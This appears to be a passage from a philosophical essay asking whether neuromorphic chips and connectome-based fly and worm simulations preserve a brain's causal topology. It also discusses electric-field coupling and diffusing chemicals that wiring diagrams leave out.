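On an ordinary computer, we can change one neuron's stored voltage without changing the others'. We also need to know whether we can alter or destroy one neuron's mechanism without altering the others'.

### Cores that neurons share

Each SpiNNaker2 core has 128 kB of memory and runs one small program, with no operating system. Before a run, software splits the network into groups of neurons small enough to fit on a core. Each core then updates its group at regular intervals and processes synapses when spikes arrive, so it works much like an ordinary simulator on a smaller scale. Editing one core's instruction for the leak can make every neuron in its group leak faster, while neurons on other cores keep their original leak rate.

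A single SpiNNaker2 core can simulate many neurons, and in a demonstration described by Gonzalez and colleagues, each core simulated a whole layer. The largest possible system has over 10 million cores, according to *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024). Johannes Brinz, in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, seems to mistake these cores for neurons, saying that SpiNNaker2 has up to 10 million hardware "neurons", about as many as a zebrafish has.

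We could instead put only one neuron on each core. Gonzalez and colleagues report that their largest machine has about 5 million cores. Each neuron would then have its own processor, memory and copy of the program, so we could rewrite or destroy one neuron's mechanism alone. The cores can also generate true random numbers, so neurons on different cores wouldn't have to share a random sequence. Using one core per neuron would waste most of the machine's capacity, but it shows that the same chip can pass or fail depending on how we load the network onto it.

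Each core in Loihi 2 has a single pipeline, a series of circuits that runs a short program for each neuron. The first Loihi has the same basic architecture, and IEEE Circuits and Systems Magazine (2022) describes it as updating its neurons in a "time-multiplexed, pipelined manner", which means that the neurons take turns on the same circuits.

Its timing fits this description. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, put up to 4,095 silent neurons on one core and measured how long each step took. At that size, updates took up most of the step, so they calculated the time per update by dividing the step's length by the number of neurons. In their model, the busiest core determines how long a step takes. Spreading 4,096 neurons evenly over 128 cores would leave each core with 32 to update.

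A fault in one Loihi 2 pipeline could disable as many as 8,192 neurons, whereas a fault in a single processor running the same million neurons could disable them all. That is an improvement, but Loihi 2 still has one mechanism for each group of neurons rather than one for each neuron.

Loihi 2 can preserve less of a network's causal topology than an ordinary computer when we intervene on connections. The simulator NEST, which runs on ordinary computers, can keep a separate weight for each connection. Loihi 2 has an option to save memory by storing a repeated pattern of weights only once. If the connections from A to C and from B to D use the same stored weight of 0.5, setting it to 0 cuts both. Another option generates random connections from a single seed, so there may be no stored record of the connection from A to C to edit.

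### Separate circuits

Each neuron in BrainScaleS-2 has a capacitor whose voltage represents the neuron's membrane voltage. Incoming currents charge the capacitor, and a leak pulls its voltage back towards the resting value. Pehle and colleagues say that "no differential equation gets solved" while the network runs. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* describes the first BrainScaleS as solving the equations implicitly, but on either description the chip doesn't store the voltage as a number and update it in steps.

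An analog neuromorphic chip removes several of the problems with programs. The voltage in the circuit rises smoothly when the modelled voltage does, whereas a binary number can only change in steps. No processor has to update the neurons in sequence, and neurons that fire together in the model also fire together in physical time.

We can also intervene on one neuron's mechanism, because each neuron's circuit has its own 80 bits of settings and 24 analogue parameters. We could make A leak faster, or disconnect the current that makes A less excitable after it has been active, without changing the other 511 circuits. A broken capacitor in A's circuit would stop A from working, but every other neuron would still respond to its inputs in the same way.

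Small manufacturing variations between the circuits confirm that the mechanisms are separate, since neurons that take turns on one circuit can't differ in this way. When Pehle and colleagues gave all 512 circuits the same settings, these variations made the circuits behave differently, so each one needed its own calibration.

BrainScaleS-2 therefore has the one-to-one correspondence that a shared processor lacks, at least for the voltages. But its neurons are not a numerical simulation in our sense, because they don't consist of stored numbers that a program updates. The chip is closer to the brain in which silicon replaces each neuron. Its success supports people like Smythe, who expect special hardware to work where a program would fail, rather than Chalmers's claim about programs.

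The chip can preserve the network's causal topology even though it runs a thousand times faster, because events stay in the same order if everything speeds up together. A time constant of 10 ms in a neuron becomes 10 microseconds in the circuit. In one experiment, a simulated bee's search for food and return to its nest took 200 ms instead of 200 seconds. Anything the chip interacts with must also respond faster. To let the chip control a real robot, its makers used actuators of the kind found in hard drives, which respond to pulses lasting about 10 microseconds.

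### Spikes, waiting and learning

Even in BrainScaleS-2, separate neurons exchange spikes through a router that serves the whole chip, whereas an axon carries only one neuron's spikes. A spike leaves its neuron as a digital packet and passes through the router to a row of synapses. Each synapse stores a 6-bit address and responds only to packets that match it. If one bit of that address flips, the synapse will respond to a different source, much as a one-bit error on an ordinary computer can send A's spikes to the wrong neuron.

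On Loihi 2, spikes travel horizontally and then vertically across the grid, so messages from many neurons share links. Timcheck and colleagues ran the same network with its cores in different places and found that congestion made some arrangements much slower than others. For Chalmers, moving a system's parts does not by itself change its causal topology, so the arrangement matters only if that topology includes physical timing.

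Unlike neurons in a brain, the cores also have to wait for one another. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) explains that each core in the first Loihi sends its neighbours a message when it finishes a step, and doesn't move on until it has the messages it needs. Heavy activity in one part of the network can therefore delay neurons that have no connection to it. The delay makes no difference in simulated time, because all the neurons wait for the same step. But a core that broke down and never sent its message would presumably stop the entire network, including neurons that receive no input from it.

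BrainScaleS-2 still relies on shared processors for learning. The circuit at each synapse measures how closely the spikes it receives coincide with the neuron's own spikes. Two processors read these measurements and calculate new weights, each for half of the chip's 131,072 synapses. Editing one processor's program could therefore change how 65,536 synapses learn. In a brain, we could in principle alter the chemistry that strengthens one synapse without affecting the rest. BrainScaleS-2 thus has separate mechanisms for its neurons' voltages but not for changes in their connections. This difference matters if the right grain includes learning, as it must for any network whose behaviour depends on learning.

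### Whether the chips duplicate anything

Brinz asks whether neuromorphic hardware duplicates a network or only simulates it. He explains the difference with a simple model of a forest fire, in which burning trees ignite their neighbours. A laptop running the model only simulates the fire. Students who follow the model's rules by lighting candles on a chessboard also only simulate it, because they spread the flames themselves, even though the flames are real. If the students replace the candles with matches close enough to ignite one another, they duplicate the fire as the model describes it, because the matches, like the trees, catch fire from their burning neighbours.

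A computation doesn't depend on a particular material, so Brinz relaxes these conditions for computations in the brain. He keeps two requirements:

- For each variable in the model, the hardware must have a measurable quantity that rises and falls in proportion to it.
- The hardware must have the structure that the model describes, with artificial neurons acting locally on the synapses next to them.

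An ordinary digital computer fails the first requirement. It typically stores a connection's strength in 32 capacitors, each either charged or discharged, so no voltage rises in proportion to the strength. A memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, can represent the strength directly. Brinz concludes that analogue chips with memristor synapses are candidates for duplicating small networks.

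SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2 fail the first requirement too, since they store numbers in binary. BrainScaleS-2 is harder to classify. It stores each weight as a 6-bit number, but the weight sets the size of a measurable current pulse. Each neuron circuit has its own column of 256 synapses, so the receiving side is local, but the sending side is not because spikes pass through the router.

Only the second requirement has much to do with causal topology. A simulation can respond correctly to every intervention without using a quantity proportional to the neuron's voltage. If SpiNNaker2 ran one neuron per core, each neuron would have its own mechanism, but the chip would still fail the first requirement.

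Brinz defends making duplication depend on a model by arguing that we already judge duplicates this way. A mechanical heart duplicates a natural heart's pumping, and a heart printed from human cells duplicates its tissue, although the two replacements are very different. He requires only that the measured values stay within the model's margin of error, since no natural system could achieve an exact match.

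Another objection is that if a fire in Germany duplicates one in Portugal, then Germany must duplicate Portugal, because the model ignores everything else about the two countries. Brinz answers that the model describes a fire, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about a country. For the same reason, a chip that duplicates a simple model of spiking doesn't duplicate a brain. From a more detailed brain model, Brinz derives six criteria, including ion transport and synapses that respond to dopamine. He thinks different existing technologies meet nearly all of these criteria, but no single machine comes close to meeting all six.

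The most important objection for digital chips is that a stored number might be a higher-level property of the hardware, as temperature is of moving molecules. Brinz replies that temperatures have a physical order, while the order of stored numbers depends on a coding convention. Under a different code, the same charges could stand for a smaller number.

This reply overlooks the circuits that use the numbers. As with Ma and Kanai's transistor, we can rename the patterns, but the processor's comparison circuit will still produce a spike for some of them and not for others. The machine therefore gives the patterns a real order, although Brinz is right that no voltage in it grows in proportion to the number.

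He adds that the capacitors for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected neurons. This resembles Smythe's objection about capacitors, and the same answer applies, since one number can depend on another through the processor.

Finally, Brinz considers the suggestion that a simulation contains virtual neurons with virtual voltages. Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real, but accepts that a virtual voltage isn't an ordinary voltage. Brinz also cites Beisbart's argument that a program doesn't determine which objects it contains, since the same program could represent a spreading fire or a spreading disease. This is a problem for the view that simulations contain virtual objects such as trees, but not for the claim about causal topology, because a fire and a disease that follow the same rules have the same topology at that grain, whatever their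 parts are.

### Koch's claim about consciousness

Relying on integrated information theory, Koch predicts in *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* (2018) that conventional computers will never experience anything, and says that building human-level consciousness "requires neuromorphic computer architectures".

If the theory is right, knowing that a chip is neuromorphic isn't enough to judge whether it could be conscious. Two neurons on one Loihi 2 core affect each other only through circuits that serve the whole core. Under the theory, two units can't share a part, so these neurons probably don't count as separate units. Giving each neuron its own core wouldn't solve the problem, because the links between cores would still be shared. The router on BrainScaleS-2 raises the same difficulty. Chips that couple hardware neurons directly to memristor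 synapses seem more promising.

Koch claims only that neuromorphic architecture is necessary for consciousness, so he could accept that many neuromorphic chips would feel nothing. Chalmers has no reason to prefer this hardware. If an ordinary computer preserves the right dependencies over whole steps, moving the simulation to a neuromorphic chip that preserves the same dependencies should not change what the simulation experiences.

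## Fly and worm simulations built from wiring diagrams

A simulation can preserve only the dependencies that its equations contain, whatever hardware it runs on. To simulate a real brain, researchers first have to find those dependencies. They have done part of this work for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* by using electron microscope images to trace each animal's connectome, a wiring diagram of its neurons and the synapses between them.

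Like a causal topology, a connectome lists connections among parts. It records where neurons meet but not what each neuron does to the next, which a causal topology also includes.

### A fly brain as equations

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of the fly's central brain into a simulation of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a voltage, v, and a second variable, g, for the input it is receiving:

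dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms
dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

The resting voltage is −52 mV and the threshold is −45 mV, so a neuron fires when v rises by 7 mV. A spike reaches its targets after 1.8 ms and changes each target's g by

± 0.275 mV × number of synapses,

with a plus sign if the sender is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory.

If a neuron receives one spike through 100 synapses, its g jumps by 27.5 mV. But g decays faster than v can respond, so v rises by only 4.3 mV and the neuron doesn't fire. Two such spikes at once raise v by 8.7 mV, which is enough to make it fire.

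The ingredients of the model come from different places:

| Ingredient | Where it comes from | Can differ between neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Connections and numbers of synapses | The connectome | Yes |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | A prediction from the images of each neuron's synapses | Yes |
| Resting voltage, threshold, time constants, delay | Earlier recordings and models | No |
| Effect of one synapse (0.275 mV) | Fitted | No |

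Shiu and colleagues fitted the last number so that when neurons that taste sugar fire 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis, fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

Whether each neuron excites or inhibits others is less certain than which neurons it connects to. About 24% of the neurons probably use glutamate, which can excite or inhibit in a fly, but the model treats them all as inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made them excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. The model treats neurons that use dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, although their real effects are often more complicated.

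The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, neuropeptides and the fly's internal states, such as hunger. Its neurons fire only when stimulated. Its connection strengths never change, so it could meet at most the simplest of the three specifications for a replacement chip.

### How many predictions held

Shiu and colleagues tested the model by switching neurons on or off in the simulation and then doing the same in living flies, using genetic changes that make chosen neurons respond to light. In the largest experiment, they activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and checked whether the fly moved its proboscis, which MN9 controls. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 types also caused movement, though the model predicted they would not.

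Across all the experiments, 91% of the model's 164 predictions matched what the flies did. This figure is high partly because 106 of the predictions came from one experiment in which most of the neuron types tested did not move the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, compared with the model's 101. Without that experiment, the model's accuracy is 84%.

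Some of the model's correct predictions are hard to make by looking at the wiring. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that can trigger grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, the first group activates aBN1 strongly and the second hardly does, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the model lets the second group's signals through, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried this in a fly.

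The model's success also depends on the measured wiring. With the real connection weights, sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz activated MN9 in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights at random, the same firing activated MN9 in one simulation out of 100.

But most of the predictions are only about whether a neuron responds or a movement occurs, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the exact firing rates to be right. When they made every synapse 30% stronger and adjusted the stimulation to compensate, 95% of the predictions stayed the same. This is reassuring for someone looking for the neurons involved in feeding, but it also means that the experiments can barely distinguish the fly's brain from a network with quite different synaptic strengths. The results are good evidence that the model contains many of the real routes of influence in two circuits, but much weaker evidence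 about how strongly each neuron affects the next.

Two of the errors show how a model can lose a dependence. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but does nothing to MN9 in the model. Phantom seems to inhibit Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, which helps to drive MN9. If Scapula is normally active in a fly, Phantom can suppress it and so free Roundup from inhibition. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. This explanation is a guess, but a model without background activity certainly loses any influence that works by interrupting it.

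The other error concerns Usnea, a type of neuron that is necessary for normal feeding in flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea, feeding suffered in the same way as when they silenced the neurons. Usnea may therefore act through neuropeptides, which the model omits.

These faults are in the model, unlike those of a shared processor. The computer can carry out the model's equations perfectly and so have the model's causal topology, but the model lacks some of the fly's causal topology. Chalmers's claim covers only well-designed simulations, so the errors don't refute it, but they mean that this simulation is not yet an example of what he describes.

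### One wiring diagram with several patterns of dependence

Suppose neurons A and B each have 100 synapses onto neuron C, and each fires once. We can keep this wiring and vary the properties that a connectome doesn't measure:

| Properties | Does C fire after A alone? | After B alone? | After A and B together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the fly model, A and B both excitatory | No | No | Yes |
| Each synapse counts for 0.45 mV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
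| The same, but B is inhibitory | Yes | No | No |
| As in the first row, but B's spikes take 20 ms longer | No | No | No |

In the last row, the effect of A's spike partly leaks away before B's arrives, so C's voltage rises by only 6.5 mV. A lower threshold would have the same effect as stronger synapses. With the same wiring diagram, C can therefore respond to either neuron alone, only to both together, to A unless B is active, or to neither.

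Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, make the same distinction for the whole fly brain. A connectome shows the paths by which neurons can affect one another, but not how strongly they do so in a living animal. They call a model of the actual effects an "effectome" and propose estimating it by stimulating neurons and using the connectome to narrow down the possibilities.

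In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) examined how much a connectome narrows down a network's possible activity. They used pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" stood in for a brain, and a "student" had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how active each is without input and how steeply its activity rises with input. Because these properties were unknown, the student's activity could differ from the teacher's despite the identical wiring. They then adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, and checked whether it also matched the rest.

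Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance. The number needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on how many neurons it had. This held for several teachers, including ones based on the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and on the adult fly's sense of direction. Students without the teacher's wiring failed to predict the unrecorded neurons.

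Simulating a large brain may therefore not require recording every neuron. But the teacher was itself a simulated network and had nothing like the diffusing chemicals that Usnea may use. Finding a few unknown numbers for a student that already has the right general form is easier than building a model without knowing which kinds of influence to include.

Modellers can also fill in missing properties by training a network to do what the animal does. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that takes its connections from the fly and gets other properties from training on a visual task. Lappalainen and colleagues find that this strategy is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains.

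### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists can recognise the same neuron in different worms. That makes a state map easy to choose, because the neuron called RID in a model corresponds to RID in the animal. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the ability to identify neurons across worms to do in a living network what the intervention test requires.

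Randi and colleagues modified worms so that light could activate a single neuron and every neuron glowed more brightly when active. Each worm lay still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron in its head while the microscope recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

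In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. A separate test identified pairs in which there was clearly no response. Many pairs passed neither test, so the first neuron may still influence the second in some of them. Responses also varied between trials and between worms, sometimes in sign.

For comparison, Randi and colleagues activated the same neurons in a simulation based on the worm's connectome. The simulation followed signals along every path, because one neuron can respond to another through several intermediaries. Its predictions partly matched the measurements. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, and directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart.

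But overall the agreement was poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the simulation scored below 0, which means guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many directly connected pairs showed no influence. Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the measurements, without adding any new ones. The fit improved but stayed poor, so wrong strengths and signs were probably not the whole problem.

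The simulation also left out signaling by chemicals released outside synapses. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In the worm, all three responded strongly. The shortest wired routes from RID to them rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. The responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that cannot release certain chemicals outside synapses. The experiment found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way.

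These signals travel without a wired connection, but if activating RID changes URX, that dependence is part of the worm's causal topology. A simulation that omits it gets the topology wrong even if it includes every synapse correctly.

Randi and colleagues acknowledge that part of the disagreement may come from the simulation's assumptions about timing and other properties. The worms were also not quite normal, since they were immobilised for the recordings and came from a modified strain that moved at less than a quarter of the usual speed even when free. But the responses to RID and the directly connected pairs that showed no response conflict with the wiring diagram whatever simulation we use.

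The atlas is quite a severe test of a model, but passing it would not be enough to certify the model. The atlas averages responses over 30 seconds, so it gives little information about the exact timing of signals. It also combines data from many animals, and the average pattern may not exactly match that of any single worm. Randi and colleagues also stimulated only one neuron at a time. In the table above, the first and last versions of C both stay silent when A or B is stimulated alone, and they differ only when A and B are stimulated together.

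An experiment like this also can't show what would happen if we cut one connection and left everything else intact. The review *Connectomes* says that changing individual synapses on a large scale is still only an aspiration in living animals, while in a simulation it just means editing a number. For now, we can apply the stronger versions of the intervention test only in the simulation.

Modellers have started to test their simulations against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates part of the worm's movement circuit, stimulates the simulated neurons one by one, and compares the resulting map with the measured one. This is a better test than checking whether the simulated activity looks realistic, because it compares how each neuron affects the others.

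### Giving the simulated fly a body

Adding a body to a simulation lets it produce visible behavior, but can make it harder to tell how much its simulated neurons contribute to that behavior. Researchers first developed detailed simulated fly bodies separately from whole-brain models. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the first version of one such body, NeuroMechFly, has 65 segments and 122 degrees of freedom in its joints, but these bodies have mostly had simple controllers.

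In early 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had connected an emulated fruit fly brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that the emulation was complete and was producing several behaviours. In Eon's video, a simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

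Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulation that combines Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and a NeuroMechFly body. The brain and body exchange information every 15 ms. A few neurons in the brain model control walking speed, turning, grooming and feeding, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each neuron in the small simulated set affects the body. Eon calls the visual input "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

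The brain model also leaves the leg movements to a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies. The model sends a signal that amounts to "go forward" or "turn left", and the controller produces the steps. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, do this job. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulates none of them. So if silencing one of those neurons changed a real fly's step, we couldn't repeat the experiment in Eon's fly.

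*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that realistic walking is weak evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. The researchers connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They routed signals from the legs to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a machine-learning network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because only the machine-learning network was trained.

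The criticism applies to only some parts of Eon's fly. Shiu's brain model predicted responses in living flies before anyone attached it to a body, and shuffling its connections made it fail. But in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network attached to this body in the same way might produce a walking fly, and that nobody can tell whether Eon's does better without the unpublished details. Shiu accepts that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

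Other recent work simulates more of the nervous system. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the brain's connectome into the controller. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) also includes the nerve cord. Its network of 172,433 neurons runs in a simulated body without training, to test what the wiring contributes by itself. The paper also cites simulations of the nerve cord that identified a small circuit responsible for the rhythm of walking.

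The sphinx's problem doesn't arise here because the network isn't trained, so no learned component can make up for bad wiring. The network has many more of the fly's parts and connections than Shiu's model, but it keeps every parameter of that model at its published value, so its cells still share one threshold and one set of time constants. Enlarging the wiring diagram can't supply the thresholds and time constants of individual cells.

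### Models trained to predict activity

All these simulations start from the parts of a nervous system. One could instead train a machine-learning model on recordings of a brain to predict what the brain will do next, without giving the model a wiring diagram. Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, proposes copying animals this way. His emulators would learn from simultaneous recordings of brain activity and behaviour, and he thinks good enough ones might also have the animals' conscious states.

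Mitelut calculates that recording from 128 brain regions in each of 15 rodents for two years would produce roughly as much data as he estimates was used to train GPT-4. But a mouse has about 70 million neurons, so each region would contain more than half a million on average. The emulator would not represent these neurons individually, so we couldn't use it to test what would happen if a single neuron fell silent.

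Recording every neuron would let a model represent each one, but the model could still get the dependencies between them wrong. Suppose neuron A makes B fire after 2 ms and C after 4 ms, and B has no effect on C. In the recordings, C always fires 2 ms after B, so a model could predict C perfectly from B alone. Silencing B would then stop C from firing in the model but not in the real network.

The example shows that an emulator may not capture the brain's causal pathways, however accurate its predictions, unless its training data include interventions or something else rules out the wrong pathways. Mitelut's claim that emulators capture these pathways implicitly, because they model the brain's activity and behaviour together, therefore may not hold. Biological structure can help rule out wrong pathways. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares ordinary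 machine-learning networks with networks that have spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. Some of these features improved predictions of what happens when researchers disturb neural activity, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice.

A model trained on recordings can still have parts that correspond to individual neurons. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* describes a worm model that predicts each neuron's activity from the past activity of the neurons that connect to it. Because each neuron has its own variable, the modellers can activate one in the model and follow the effects, which they call "virtual optogenetics". Comparing those effects with the effects in a real worm could show that the model has learned the wrong dependencies.

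Mitelut conjectures that behaviour and conscious states depend only on the sequence of activity in the brain and not on what causes it. If so, someone could produce the same experience by driving every neuron from outside. Chalmers has to reject this because he denies that a videotape that goes through the right sequence of states has a mind. If Mitelut is right, an emulator with the wrong dependencies could still have the experience, even though it lacks the brain's causal topology.

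His evidence is that surgeons can make awake patients see images or feel emotions by applying a current to the brain, and that light can trigger perceptions in mice. These experiments show that an experience can begin with an outside cause. But after the current arrives, the patient's neurons still affect one another as usual. Testing the conjecture would require driving all the neurons involved from outside while preventing them from influencing one another, which no surgeon has done.

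## Electric fields, diffusing chemicals and metabolism

The fly and worm simulations leave out influences that don't pass through synapses, such as the chemicals the worm neuron RID uses to act at a distance. Some of these influences are electrical. When many neurons are active together, the currents around them create an electric field, which slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. Experiments on the hippocampus suggest that the brain's own fields can make a neuron fire, although neuroscientists long thought these fields were too weak.

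### Activity that crosses a cut

Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically*, studied slices of mouse hippocampus that produce a slow rhythm like one seen in deep sleep. The activity travels along the slice as a wave at about 0.1 metres per second. Durand explains in *Neural WiFi* that the wave doesn't depend on synapses or on gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells. It kept going when his laboratory removed calcium from the fluid around the cells, which stops synapses from working, and also when they blocked gap junctions.

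Diffusing chemicals were too slow to explain this. At 0.1 metres per second, a wave covers 400 micrometres in 4 milliseconds, while a potassium ion would typically take tens of seconds to diffuse that far.

The researchers then built a device that measured the field at one place in the slice and applied an opposite field to cancel it. The wave stopped there. Applying fields of 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre, about as strong as the tissue's own, changed the wave's speed. Finally, they cut right through the slice, and the wave crossed gaps of up to 400 micrometres.

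| Intervention | What a model with only wired connections predicts | What happened in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Block the synapses and gap junctions | The wave stops | It continues at the same speed |
| Cancel the field at one place | The wave continues | It stops there |
| Cut through the slice | The wave stops at the cut | It crosses a narrow gap |

A simulation built only from wired connections gives the wrong result each time. It can't properly represent the second intervention because it has no variable for the field.

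*A historical review of ephaptic field research* treats these experiments as definitive, but Chiang and colleagues claim only that the mechanism is "consistent with ephaptic coupling". An independent group, Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), found a weaker effect in the cortex in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*. They cut slices in two and left the halves touching. Each half then developed its own rhythm, so the field was not strong enough to keep them synchronized. When the researchers applied a transmitter to change one half's rhythm, the other half's rhythm shifted in the same direction in 10 of 16 slices. The shift took about 17 seconds, and the two rhythms didn't match exactly.

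Rebollo and colleagues also turned one half upside down. The field still reached the inverted half, but that half's rhythm no longer followed the other's. They tried this in only three slices, though the result fits their explanation that the fields affect cells only when the layers of the cortex line up.

Some evidence also comes from living animals. Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Epileptic Activity Propagation by Electric Field Coupling*, a conference abstract from Durand's laboratory, induced epileptic activity in four anaesthetised rats and cut through the hippocampus. About 54% of the brief bursts between seizures crossed the cut. An insulating layer in the cut blocked them, which the researchers took as further evidence for a field. But a solid layer would also block chemicals, so the speed of the bursts, again close to 0.1 metres per second, is better evidence for a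 field. Rebollo and colleagues had ruled out diffusion more directly. They put a Teflon barrier between their half-slices, and the field still reached the other side, presumably because current could flow around it.

It seems fairly clear that electric fields can carry activity between neurons in a brain slice. It is less certain how much they matter in a healthy brain, where the synapses are working too.

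Electric fields too weak to make a neuron fire can still affect when it fires. Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, applied fields to neurons in slices of rat cortex and changed the voltage at the cell body by less than 0.5 mV. The neurons' spikes still tended to synchronize with the field, especially when it varied slowly. We can see why from the leaky neuron that fired after 13.86 ms under a steady current. A constant extra 0.5 mV would make it fire about 0.7 ms sooner. In the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, far smaller shifts were enough to make the whole network's activity diverge.

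### Adding the missing influences

A better-designed simulation could include the field, so this omission, like the errors in the fly model, doesn't refute Chalmers's claim. *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* describes a simulation of 100 axons that affect one another through an electric field. When the modellers removed the field from the equations, the axons' spikes became less synchronised.

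Including the effects of electric fields makes the network much denser. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation of 31,346 neurons, letting every neuron's field affect every other neuron would add about 980 million dependencies to the network's 36 million synapses. These dependencies would also operate all the time, because a neuron's voltage contributes to the field even when the neuron isn't firing. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* reports that waves too weak to make cells fire crossed a complete cut in six hippocampal slices. A simulation whose neurons interact only through spikes would not reproduce these waves.

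A program can avoid most of the extra links by storing the field's strength at many points in space. Each neuron adds to the field at nearby points and responds to the field at its own location. Many neurons then share each stored value, which matches the physical network, where neurons also contribute to a common field. We could repeat Durand's experiment in the simulation by fixing the stored values in one place at 0.

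Unlike in a wiring diagram, position now matters. Turning over half a slice leaves the synapses within that half intact but changes how it responds to the other half, which changes the causal topology. A simulation can include this dependence by storing each neuron's position and orientation, without arranging the computer's parts in the same way.

Chemicals that spread by diffusion need similar treatment. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth uses Cao's example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas of the brain.

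This is a serious problem for a chip in living tissue, but less so for a program. The program could divide the brain into small cubes and store the concentration, c, in each:

next c = c + k × (sum of the six neighbouring values − 6c) + release − breakdown

Here k depends on how fast the chemical spreads. If a cube has a concentration of 10, its six neighbours have 4 each, and k is 0.1, then the next value is 10 + 0.1 × (24 − 60), or 6.4, before any release or breakdown. Each cube's next concentration depends directly only on the cube itself, its neighbours and the cells inside it, so the chemical can reach distant neurons by spreading from cube to cube, without a separate link to each one.

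A simulation that divided a 1.2-litre human brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide would need about 1.2 trillion values for each chemical. By comparison, the brain has at least 86 trillion synapses if each of its 86 billion neurons has at least 1,000. We don't know whether cubes of that size would be small enough, or how many chemicals the simulation would need to include. It would probably also need variables for glia, the brain's other main type of cell, which help to clear transmitter and potassium from the fluid around neurons.

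Metabolism affects signalling as well. A neuron spends most of its energy on pumps that keep sodium and potassium at different concentrations inside and outside the cell. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that because these pumps use ATP, whether a neuron can fire depends on its energy supply at that moment. Seth also cites evidence that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A program could store each neuron's levels of ATP and these compounds, and update both with every spike.

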